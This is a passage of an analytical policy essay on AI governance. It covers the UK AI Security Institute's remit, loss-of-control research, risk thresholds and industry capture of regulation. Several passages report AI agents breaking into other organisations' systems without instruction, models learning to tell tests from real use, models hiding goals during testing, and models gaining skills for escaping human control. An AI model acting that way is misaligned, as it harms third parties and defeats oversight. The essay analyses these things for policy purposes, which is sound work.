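Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. He pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. He also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

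Kyle replied that his department handled bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of tackling discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Britain had made the same argument at Bletchley, except that the other forum was then abroad rather than inside the department. The reply answers part of Birtwistle's question. But a scheme that helps inventors find fixes doesn't replace a body whose technical staff examine the newest models before release, and Kyle didn't say who would now check those models for bias.

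The cut may have changed less in practice than on paper. Neither Birtwistle nor Dudfield named a bias project that the AI Security Institute would have to close, and the institute has not confined itself to weapons and crime since. Its website features a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people, which falls well within the old heading of social effects.

The new remit also keeps some present harms. The criminal misuse team exists to study fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have identifiable victims, but both are crimes. When a bank's software marks down applicants by postcode, or a welfare agency's software wrongly flags disabled people for investigation, there is no attacker to catch, and in the welfare case the state is doing the damage. An institute set up to protect the country from its enemies isn't well placed to look for such harms. This seems a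 better version of the ethics camp's complaint than the claim that Britain gave up on present harms.

But security failures can hurt the same people. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry that forced services offline (Smout and James, 2026, *UK PM Burnham Warns AI Could Outpace Human Control*). Three years earlier, Amnesty's Damini Satija had accused the same ministry of using technology unfairly against disabled claimants. Both problems matter to claimants, but only security remains within the institute's remit.

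By October 2026 ministers were again talking about the two kinds of harm together. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the government's responsibility "begins with protecting people from new social harms". He cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. He then discussed the institute and its experts as a separate matter. He didn't mention discrimination in the part of the speech about social harms.

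### Did security crowd out loss of control?

The safety camp feared that a focus on misuse would crowd out all other risks. A security agency is used to human adversaries, so bioweapons and hacking are familiar kinds of threat, but a model that slips out of its developers' control has no hostile state or criminal gang behind it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) count both renamings, along with the summits' progression from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", as part of a retreat from checking for catastrophic risk before models are released. But they also write that each change had its own cause, and that outside testing of models' behaviour grew over the same period.

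In Britain, the record since February 2025 mostly contradicts the fear. Kyle ended his letter by citing Bengio's scientific report and writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. According to the House of Lords Library, two of the institute's teams work directly on the problem. The control team designs and tests ways of preventing an AI system from undermining the people in charge of it. In one of these, a second AI system monitors the first and flags suspicious behaviour for people to audit. The alignment team funds outside research on getting models to do what people intend, and looks for methods that would still work with little or no human supervision.

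The government also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for a loss-of-control emergency. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents, and that developers prepare ways to contain them. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models were improving at some of the skills they would need to escape human control. The institute didn't know how quickly these skills would advance or whether models would use them.

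On 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, used his annual speech on threats to raise "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight". He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype and wasn't forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. His remarks prompted a House of Lords question for debate on loss of control the following January. He gave the speech eight months after ministers had supposedly narrowed AI policy to security, so a security framing can evidently include loss of control, at least when the people using it want it to.

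These events carry more weight than later ones because they came before the break-ins of summer 2026, after which almost any institute would have talked about control. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) listed "AI loss of control risk" among the dangers that ministers might address by strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government also wanted a way to identify and report near misses, but it had settled none of the details.

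The institute's directors went further at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They told Burnham that, if nothing changed, AI's abilities might grow faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it. They said they were highly uncertain, but warned that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read the main conclusion to the committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. The letter is hard to reconcile with the charge that the institute had lost interest in loss of control.

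However, a list of projects doesn't show how an institute divides its time. Narayan put the institute's technical staff at over a hundred, without saying how many worked on control and how many on cyberattacks or crime. The safety camp's complaint could therefore be right about how the institute assigns staff, even if it is wrong about which subjects the institute studies. Seth and Sankarapu also point out that a model that hides a goal during testing behaves the same as one that never had the goal. More tests of the usual kind wouldn't tell the two apart, however the institute divided its staff.

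The complaint is stronger in the United States. Lutnick's list of risks omitted loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" seemed to exclude it, since in June 2025 nobody could point to a serious case outside a laboratory. The ethics camp had asked governments for much the same standard of evidence in 2023, when it contrasted speculation with documented harm. Lutnick adopted that standard, but his list kept bioweapons, a risk many of those critics had also called speculative, and left out discrimination, which they had documented.

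By the autumn of 2026, the word "demonstrable" had become a reason to study failures of control. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to, so this kind of failure was about as demonstrable as a risk can be. It was also a cybersecurity risk, so CAISI could study it without any change to its remit. CAISI would still miss a failure of control that involved no hacking, such as an agency coming to depend on a system it no longer understood.

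### Defence bodies as partners and users

The AI Now Institute was more concerned about who would be working with the British institute. In AI Now's response to the renaming, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She said attackers could exploit weaknesses in such systems, and adversaries could extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate these risks, but worried that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" would give the systems a "clean chit", or clean bill of health, before they were ready. She also wanted evaluation insulated from the companies, which relates to the charge of industry capture.

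Khlaaf's inference goes beyond what Kyle wrote. His letter described the defence laboratory's scientists helping the institute assess whether AI has scientific abilities that could serve both civil and military ends. That is a sensible use of people who understand chemical weapons, and it doesn't make the defence ministry a customer. Testers can also draw on an organisation's expertise without taking orders from it. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute had moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business for the prime minister. Its stated mission, which did not include the word "security", was to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

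A sounder worry behind the complaint is that people could mistake one kind of test for another. Suppose an army wants to use a model to summarise field reports, and the institute has found that the model gives little help to someone trying to make a nerve agent. That test is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the model confuses two villages with similar names. Even though the test was sound, people may die if officers treat it as clearance to use the model for field reports.

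Security ties at the top of government have since grown. In September 2026, ministers appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). One appointment doesn't establish much, since it could bring security thinking into the institute or bring the institute's concerns about control into the security establishment.

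### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, develop this worry into an argument about risk limits. They start by asking, as engineers do of any dangerous machine, how safe it must be before anyone may use it. The answer depends on a society's risk tolerance, which is how much risk its people are willing to bear, and on a risk threshold, which turns that tolerance into a measured level of exposure above which somebody must act and below which people may accept the risk.

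They take the method from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian reactors. Starr distinguished between valuing societal risk, the probability of a single event that kills many people, and valuing individual risk, the chance that any one person dies in a given year. The difference affects how harms add up. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day each, but someone who values individual risk counts the year-long disability as worse because it falls on one life.

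Starr thought military organisations and autocratic governments relied too heavily on societal risk because they cared most about preserving the regime, while democracies used a mixture of the two. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit equal to the risk people ordinarily accept in daily life, about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. This very generous limit would allow 7,000 deaths a year in a country of 70 million, and Starr wanted designers to aim far below it.

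Khlaaf and West care less about the number than about who chose it. In Starr's account, technical experts in a democracy only measure the risk, while elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it the public should bear. No government has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own limits instead, skewed by talk of an arms race with China and by speculative existential risks. The summits' record supports part of this argument. At Seoul, companies promised to choose their own thresholds for severe risk, and the governments that had hoped to propose shared thresholds before the Paris summit never did.

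Khlaaf and West then describe what they call "safety revisionism", the replacement of established safety methods and terms with vaguer versions. Their best example is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The safety limit comes first, and the case shows that the system meets it. For example, a safety device in a chemical plant might have to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, and the builder has to prove that the device meets that limit. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework for frontier models uses the safety case to set the limit. A company can much more easily argue that its product is safe if it also decides what "safe" means.

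They see the same loss of meaning in "red-teaming". In cybersecurity the term means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders, but in AI it has come to mean coaxing a model into harmful answers so that developers can patch them. They make a similar point about general tests of capability. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. They argue that a model's score on a set of puzzles does not show whether it can safely help choose targets.

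Finally, they think this threatens national security, because armed forces will adopt systems that look safe but are open to attack and prone to unpredictable mistakes. They criticise Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to evaluate such models for defence, for testing capabilities instead of applying military safety standards. They say the UK institute has taken a similar approach. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. If they are right, a policy that puts security first but ignores safety engineering makes a country less secure.

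The argument is strong on who should decide but weaker on loss of control, which Khlaaf and West regard as speculation about machines' intentions. They define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or hazardous way. An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers has affected its surroundings in that way, whatever anyone thinks about its intentions, so a traditional safety engineer would have had to treat the events of 2026 as a hazard.

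Starr's ceiling also gives results that Khlaaf and West might not welcome. The invented catastrophe, with an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, works out to just over one death per million people in a world of 8 billion, about one-eightieth of the ceiling. By individual risk alone the danger would be acceptable, which is a good reason to look at societal risk as well. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk equals the yearly chance of extinction, and the ceiling is crossed at one in 10,000. Anyone who puts the chance higher than that could use Starr's method to demand that governments restrict AI, without invoking an arms race or a new theory of risk.

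The main objection to thresholds of this kind is that nobody can show whether the true chance is above or below them, because that requires data on failures. Reactor engineers had seen few meltdowns, but they could measure how often pumps and valves broke and calculate how those faults might combine. A general-purpose model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, its makers replace it within months, and people use it for thousands of different tasks. Testing alone is slow, because a tester needs about 30,000 uses in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. The tests also have to resemble real use, and Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use.

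Khlaaf and West could answer that an army that lacks data should keep the system out of its weapons rather than abandon the limit. That argument is persuasive for a defined use. An army can measure how often a model misreads field reports, compare the result with the limit legislators have set, and refuse the system if it fails. The same goes for credit scoring or medical advice. The argument doesn't help much with an agent that might escape its developers' control, because the number of relevant uses is unknown and even one failure may be unacceptable. A legislature can still decide who has the power to stop such a project and on what evidence, but it would have to do so without a measured failure rate.

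### Does an arms race weaken regulation?

The last complaint concerns the reasoning that often comes with a security framing. If AI is a contest between states, every rule seems to help the other side. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doesn't dispute that there is a race, and he accepts the aim of national security. He argues that deregulation could serve that aim only if three assumptions held.

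The first assumption is that a lead gained through speed will last. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability also found a shrinking gap between open and closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

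The second is that rules slow innovation a great deal. Abiri says that good rules often help by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. That example is too simple, since both companies also had a lot of government support. His stronger evidence is a review which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. But that evidence is about ordinary rules, and a law that made a company wait months before training its next model would cost it more than a law requiring it to report its emissions.

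The third is that racing makes the country safer. In the near term, Abiri expects deregulation to leave cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation unchecked. In the medium term, models could guide small groups through making biological weapons, with no screening of synthetic DNA orders to stop them. In the long term, states would race to deploy systems that nobody could control. Any government would count all of these as security risks, so a ministry that dropped rules against them in the name of security would defeat its own purpose.

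A defender of the race could reasonably reply to the first point that a five-month lead may have meant little in 2024 but could be worth far more if AI systems are starting to build their successors, as the British institute's directors warned. Abiri's long-term argument then applies just as strongly, because a lead in self-improving systems is worth having only if the leader can control them. The harder question for him is what a country should do if its rival won't slow down. He ends by saying that "the only way to win this game is not to play", which works if everyone stops, but one country acting alone might suffer the disadvantages of restraint and still face the dangers of someone else's system. His evidence is good enough to show that most rules do little harm to a country's position in such a contest, but it doesn't settle what to do about the few that would do a lot.

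Security arguments are sometimes used to support regulation. On 16 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), they argued that because "our national security" was at stake, the government and not the companies should set binding safety standards, and independent audits of the models should be mandatory. Khlaaf and West wanted something similar, although several of the signatories believe in the existential risks that Khlaaf and West think have distorted the debate. Britain's plan to deal with loss of control through a cybersecurity bill is another example. Ministers had promised an AI law since 2024 without producing one, and a security law offered them a quicker way to legislate.

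### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump has been trying to rebrand all AI as "super intelligence", according to an Associated Press report on Clayton's appointment, carried by ABC News (2026), so the name doesn't imply a special interest in loss of control. The task force's stated purpose is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Days earlier, executives of AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would largely police themselves.

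The task force has a mixed membership, though in other respects it looks like a textbook case of security capture, with an intelligence chief in charge, leadership as its first aim and voluntary rules for companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, will head the force with Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president, JD Vance, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. The others named are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, so only two of the six come from intelligence or defence. Trump also said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

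The ethics camp can watch whether the force takes up the subjects handled by Ferguson's commission, such as deceptive chatbots or unfair lending software, alongside foreign hacking. The charge of capture will be hard to sustain if it does, but if those subjects disappear while the intelligence work goes ahead, the force's mixed membership will have been mostly symbolic.

Secrecy is a bigger problem with an intelligence director in charge than it was with a commerce secretary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard definition of accountability from political science, under which outsiders must be able to see what a body does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. Clayton's force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Clayton's own office routinely handles secrets. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company disclosed the attack, and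 an independent evaluator later published how it had happened. If the next such case reaches Clayton first, he could classify it or share it with other companies and the public so that they can protect themselves.

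## The charge of industry capture

Days before President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, AI executives signed the White House accord that left them largely policing themselves. Critics suspect that arrangements like this reflect industry capture, in which public policy, or the terms of debate about it, shifts to favour AI companies. Both camps make this charge, but they disagree about which way the companies have pushed policy and debate.

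### Influence and capture

The economist George Stigler published the classic account of capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes its conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In Stigler's model, established companies welcome strict rules, such as licences, because these keep newcomers out. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which companies use their influence to get weak rules or none.

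Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define industry capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a bad law that no company asked for is not capture, and neither is a useful policy that a company persuaded a government to adopt. Wei and colleagues think some industry involvement is desirable, because officials need someone to explain how the technology works.

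If an AI developer's executives have dinner with a minister, they have access. If the minister comes away convinced that the most urgent question about AI is how quickly the country adopts it, they have also set the agenda. If the ministry then drops a safety test that would have protected the public, and would have kept the test without the dinner, that is capture. Journalists can often find out about the dinner, but capture is much harder to prove because it depends on what the ministry would otherwise have done.

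Many critics leave that step out. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) treats letting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "significantly influence AI policy" as a form of capture in itself. By that definition, nearly every AI policy since 2023 is captured, including the ones critics like. The stricter definition is difficult to apply because somebody has to say what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who thinks loss of control is the greatest danger could disagree with someone who thinks it's a fantasy about whether the same law had been captured.

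### Fear as a sales pitch, or growth as an excuse

In the AI ethics version of the charge, companies profit from talk of catastrophe because it advertises their products, leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and postpones rules on present harms. The advertising claim was already being made in 2023, when *Language Models*, a guide for general readers, quoted the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose on sceptics who saw the labs' warnings as "a kind of backdoor marketing tactic". Roose joked that anyone would want to try a chatbot that might wipe out humanity.

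*AI Safety* (2024) makes the claim about postponed rules by comparing versions of the EU's AI Act. In the first draft, from April 2021, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people and appeared beside health and fundamental rights. By December 2023, the paper argues, the emphasis had moved towards the safety of the AI itself, and hidden harms from opaque systems had become a lower priority. The observation about wording is fair, but the finished Act kept its rules on AI in hiring and credit scoring and added new ones for general-purpose models. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had also fought the additions, trying to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Companies that had spread fear to get such rules would have had little reason to lobby against them.

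The code of practice that accompanies the Act is better evidence for the ethics camp. According to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), its drafters worked with industry and weakened it at every stage until protections for human rights were optional. Loss of control stayed on the code's list of systemic risks. The ethics camp's version of the charge predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that fear of catastrophe caused it. Companies may have found the human rights provisions more expensive.

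The claim about large companies also has supporters on the free-market right. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, bases its argument on Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory. Baptists campaigned to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because the closures removed their competition. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and the big developers to the bootleggers. The argument does not require anyone to be lying, and R Street calls many of the advocates sincere.

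Most of the harm from such a coalition comes from fixed costs. If a law required outside tests that cost $5 million for each new model, a company with yearly sales of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its sales on testing one model, while a start-up with sales of $20 million would spend 25%. R Street's solution is private governance by standards bodies and insurers, which is close to what many other critics mean by capture.

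AI safety critics say that companies have talked governments out of regulating by promising growth, warning about losing to China and offering voluntary pledges in place of laws. They see the Paris and New Delhi summits as the result. The ethics camp often makes the same charge. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack on AI regulation", which casts it as needless bureaucracy, along with a reversal of the federal position in the United States and a growing reluctance to regulate in the EU. The "Regulation Sacrifice" that Abiri criticises is the same argument against regulation, made in terms of national security.

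The two versions of the charge are hard to combine, because in one companies use fear to get rules and in the other they use hope to avoid them. A company could do both if it wanted rules for its rivals' future models but none for its own current products, or if it changed its mind between 2023 and 2025. But if a critic counts support for regulation and opposition to it as equally good evidence of capture, no company's behaviour could disprove the charge.

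### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and did not invite anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked about the goals of regulation and what companies wanted, then showed a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

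Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. The published abstract by Wei and colleagues also lists the social and intellectual status of industry figures and influence over the media, which came up in 7 interviews each. The researchers showed interviewees a list, which may have prompted some of these answers, and found interviewees partly through people they knew. The figures reflect what well-placed outsiders had noticed and don't measure how much each method changes policy.

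Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said developers had yet to turn AI into a successful business and so had little to protect. The other said barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The first reason no longer holds, because Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters by September 2026.

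The arguments interviewees had heard from companies were also mostly against regulation, such as that America had to win an arms race with China or that open-source models drove growth. Some executives told policymakers that anyone who really understood the technology wouldn't be afraid of it, which would be an odd argument for companies that use fear as marketing. Others supported rules in public but, according to Wei and colleagues, were often much less supportive in private.

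Some of the agenda-setting pushed present harms aside without mentioning catastrophe. One AI ethics researcher said that a focus on text and image generation allowed policing, military use and surveillance to be ignored. Another complaint was that companies treated demographic variety in generated images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics. Companies can therefore also use the ethics camp's own vocabulary to narrow the discussion.

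Interviewees gave a few specific examples. Cédric O, a former French minister, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would exempt it. After a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft, Microsoft became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The French example comes closer to capture because it involves a specific legal change rather than attendance at a forum.

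Even so, most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues thought it premature to claim capture while the debate continued. Less than three years later, the United States still had no federal law requiring testing before release, so the fear of weak rules looks better founded now. But voters, Congress or the president could be the cause as easily as the companies.

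### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues took the opposite view and called capture an emergency. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and private meetings to bribery, "ethics washing" and "playing victim". The team then labelled 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared for its relevance to the subject, and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The articles contained 249 instances of the mechanisms. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none.

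Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for 44, and had none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and agreed on a final set. Some of the differences were plain mistakes, but with so little initial agreement, another pair of readers might have reached quite different totals.

The choice of articles also made a large difference, as the shares below show.

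| Label | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |
| Inconsistent rules | 12% | 5% |

Lobbying appears in ten of the articles that researchers noticed and shared, and in about two of the Reuters articles. The difference probably arises both because people who study capture share the worst cases and because Reuters rarely reports on lobbying.

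A label also doesn't establish that a government changed its policy. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't show whether any mechanism affected regulation. Two of their most common labels were for companies that disregard existing laws or misinterpret them. Breaking copyright law may be serious, but it isn't the same as influencing what the law says, so many of the 249 instances wouldn't count as capture under the definition that Wei and colleagues use.

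The arguments that came with the mechanisms are more useful for choosing between the two versions. Almost half of the articles contained such an argument. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 of the 100 articles and "red tape" in 15, followed by the national interest and competitiveness. Catastrophe isn't among the 11 arguments the team identified, even though 26 of the Reuters articles came from the months around Bletchley, when extinction was widely discussed.

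This supports the AI safety version, in which companies argue for growth and against rules. It is weaker evidence against the ethics version than it first appears. Nearly all the arguments the readers found present regulation as a nuisance, but they were looking for arguments that excused capture, and might not have counted an executive who warned of extinction and asked for a licensing system. To test the ethics version, somebody would have to collect companies' warnings about catastrophe and check what those companies were lobbying for in the same month.

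Leach shows how early this kind of work can start, using two cases that did not involve claims about existential risk. Citing the legal scholar Ari Waldman, Leach points to more than fifteen hearings before one Senate committee between 2015 and 2020 in which technology executives described privacy as a matter of individual choice and control. A senator who accepts that description will write a law about consent forms and leave mass data collection alone. Leach also describes plans for public research infrastructure that officials justified as "democratizing" AI. The plans directed government money to research on very large models, in which the companies already had an interest.

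### Who pays the advisers

Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics thought the network was turning Congress's attention away from present harms and towards extinction risk, and that leading AI companies with ties to the foundation stood to gain.

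The fellows had access, and they may well have influenced the agenda. Whether this was industry influence is less clear, because a foundation isn't a company and its staff may believe what they say about extinction. But Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, so the foundation and the industry weren't entirely separate. The pattern of funding can help investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't establish capture. For that, critics would need to name a rule that the fellows helped to write and show that it served Anthropic or another company at the public's expense.

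The same standard has to apply to funding on the other side. The laboratory that produced the study by Birhane and colleagues lists grants from the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative and Luminate. The money behind the last two comes from the founder of eBay, but few people would conclude from these grants that eBay had captured the laboratory's research on industry influence.

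One expert told Wei and colleagues that some government roles stay empty unless a third party pays for them, and that companies can help fill the gap. Another thought that congressional offices with more technical expertise were less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. If that's right, a critic who wants strict rules has some reason to worry about outside experts, even when those experts' concerns are sincere. The simple solution is for Congress to pay for its own experts.

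### Seats at the summits

Companies have had good access to every summit. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) report in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that organisers have consistently kept the second day for private talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society. They see the voluntary pledges from such talks as an "illusion of progress", and note that the pledges cover a narrow band of future risks from the most advanced systems, with much less on labour, competition or children's safety.

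New Delhi was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation. But *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the major technology companies attended. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed this out on a panel that was itself held in a distant room, as the last session of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo expect similar problems in Geneva, where almost half the speakers at last year's AI for Good Summit, run by the UN's telecommunications agency, came from technology companies.

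The presence of companies at AI summits explains less about how governments frame risk than critics suggest. Companies attended both the Bletchley summit, where governments wrote about catastrophic harm, and the New Delhi summit, where governments left out the word "risk". The host governments probably contributed to that difference. India had its own reasons to want investment and wide adoption, so companies that wanted the same things did not need to capture its government. In its AI guidelines, the government tells regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes". In the months before the New Delhi summit, several American companies announced plans to expand in India. OpenAI was offering AI to educators, Anthropic was interested in farming and Indian languages, and Google was working on healthcare.

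At the summit, the journalist Karen Hao made the subtler complaint that companies controlled the meaning of words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". A government can call its AI sovereign even if it runs on a foreign company's closed model that no official can audit. Hao said that Sam Altman supports only very diluted regulation, close to voluntary standards. When someone raised AI's use of energy, Altman replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". With no critics in the main sessions, speakers didn't have to defend such remarks for long. Companies can capture the terms of discussion in this way without any change in policy, and there is fairly good evidence that they did so in New Delhi.

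### Testing by permission

A safety institute can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. At Bletchley, governments and leading companies agreed that states should help test new models before and after release, but no law backed the agreement. The American institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were also voluntary, and the British institute still has no basis in law. The EU's AI Act goes further by giving the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

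An institute might find a serious flaw a week before a model's release, and the company might disagree about how serious it is. The institute can't stop the release. It could publish its findings, but the company might then give it less time with the next model, or none. Even honest officials will hesitate to embarrass a company whose cooperation they will need later.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, add that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British institute financial support, and that the institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them, on grounds of security and intellectual property. They worry that such an institute ends up reassuring the public about a private system of safety. They compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which had an incentive to be generous to the banks that paid them.

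The comparison with credit rating agencies is useful but goes too far. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, whereas Britain has only one such institute. A captured body would also be unlikely to warn the prime minister about the limits of current safety techniques, as the institute's directors did. Voluntary access is still a problem because outsiders can't tell how much the institute would have found, or published, if companies had been required to give it access.

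Yew and Judge mainly argue that companies use safety research against binding rules. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between getting around an existing law and changing future law, and they classify open-source releases, model evaluations and alignment techniques as ways to change future law. In their account, the companies' argument about evaluations is circular. Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level, and they present the tests as rigorous enough to rely on. When lawmakers propose a binding rule, the same companies say the science of testing is too young. The proposed remedy is more research, which makes the tests look more rigorous and the voluntary promise look good enough again.

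OpenAI told American officials in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent" and that government should help develop them. A year later, Anthropic responded to California's bill on the largest models, which Governor Newsom went on to veto. In that response, Dario Amodei wrote that the early state of these practices was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Amodei has a respectable case, but only against badly written laws. A company can revise its own safety framework in a few weeks, while a legislature that writes a poor test into law may be stuck with it for years. A law can avoid this problem by requiring testing and leaving the details to a regulator. And if the tests are too crude for a statute, a company's promise to act on them shouldn't reassure the public much.

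Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety techniques fail, and they don't show that a legislature backed down because of the argument that the science is young. They come closest to tracing industry influence on a law in their discussion of open source. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final text exempts much of it. But the exemption may also have served the public, since universities and small companies use open models too.

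They also cite the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" in much the same way. After a series of scandals in 2018, the companies talked about principles, responsible practices and adjustments for bias, which were easier for them to accept than a ban on face recognition. The ethics camp's subject was useful to industry before the safety camp's was, which counts against the idea that warnings of catastrophe are especially effective at keeping regulators away.

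### The slowdown dispute of autumn 2026

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower AI development. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, though their companies compete with Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out draft legislation that would require developers of frontier models to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

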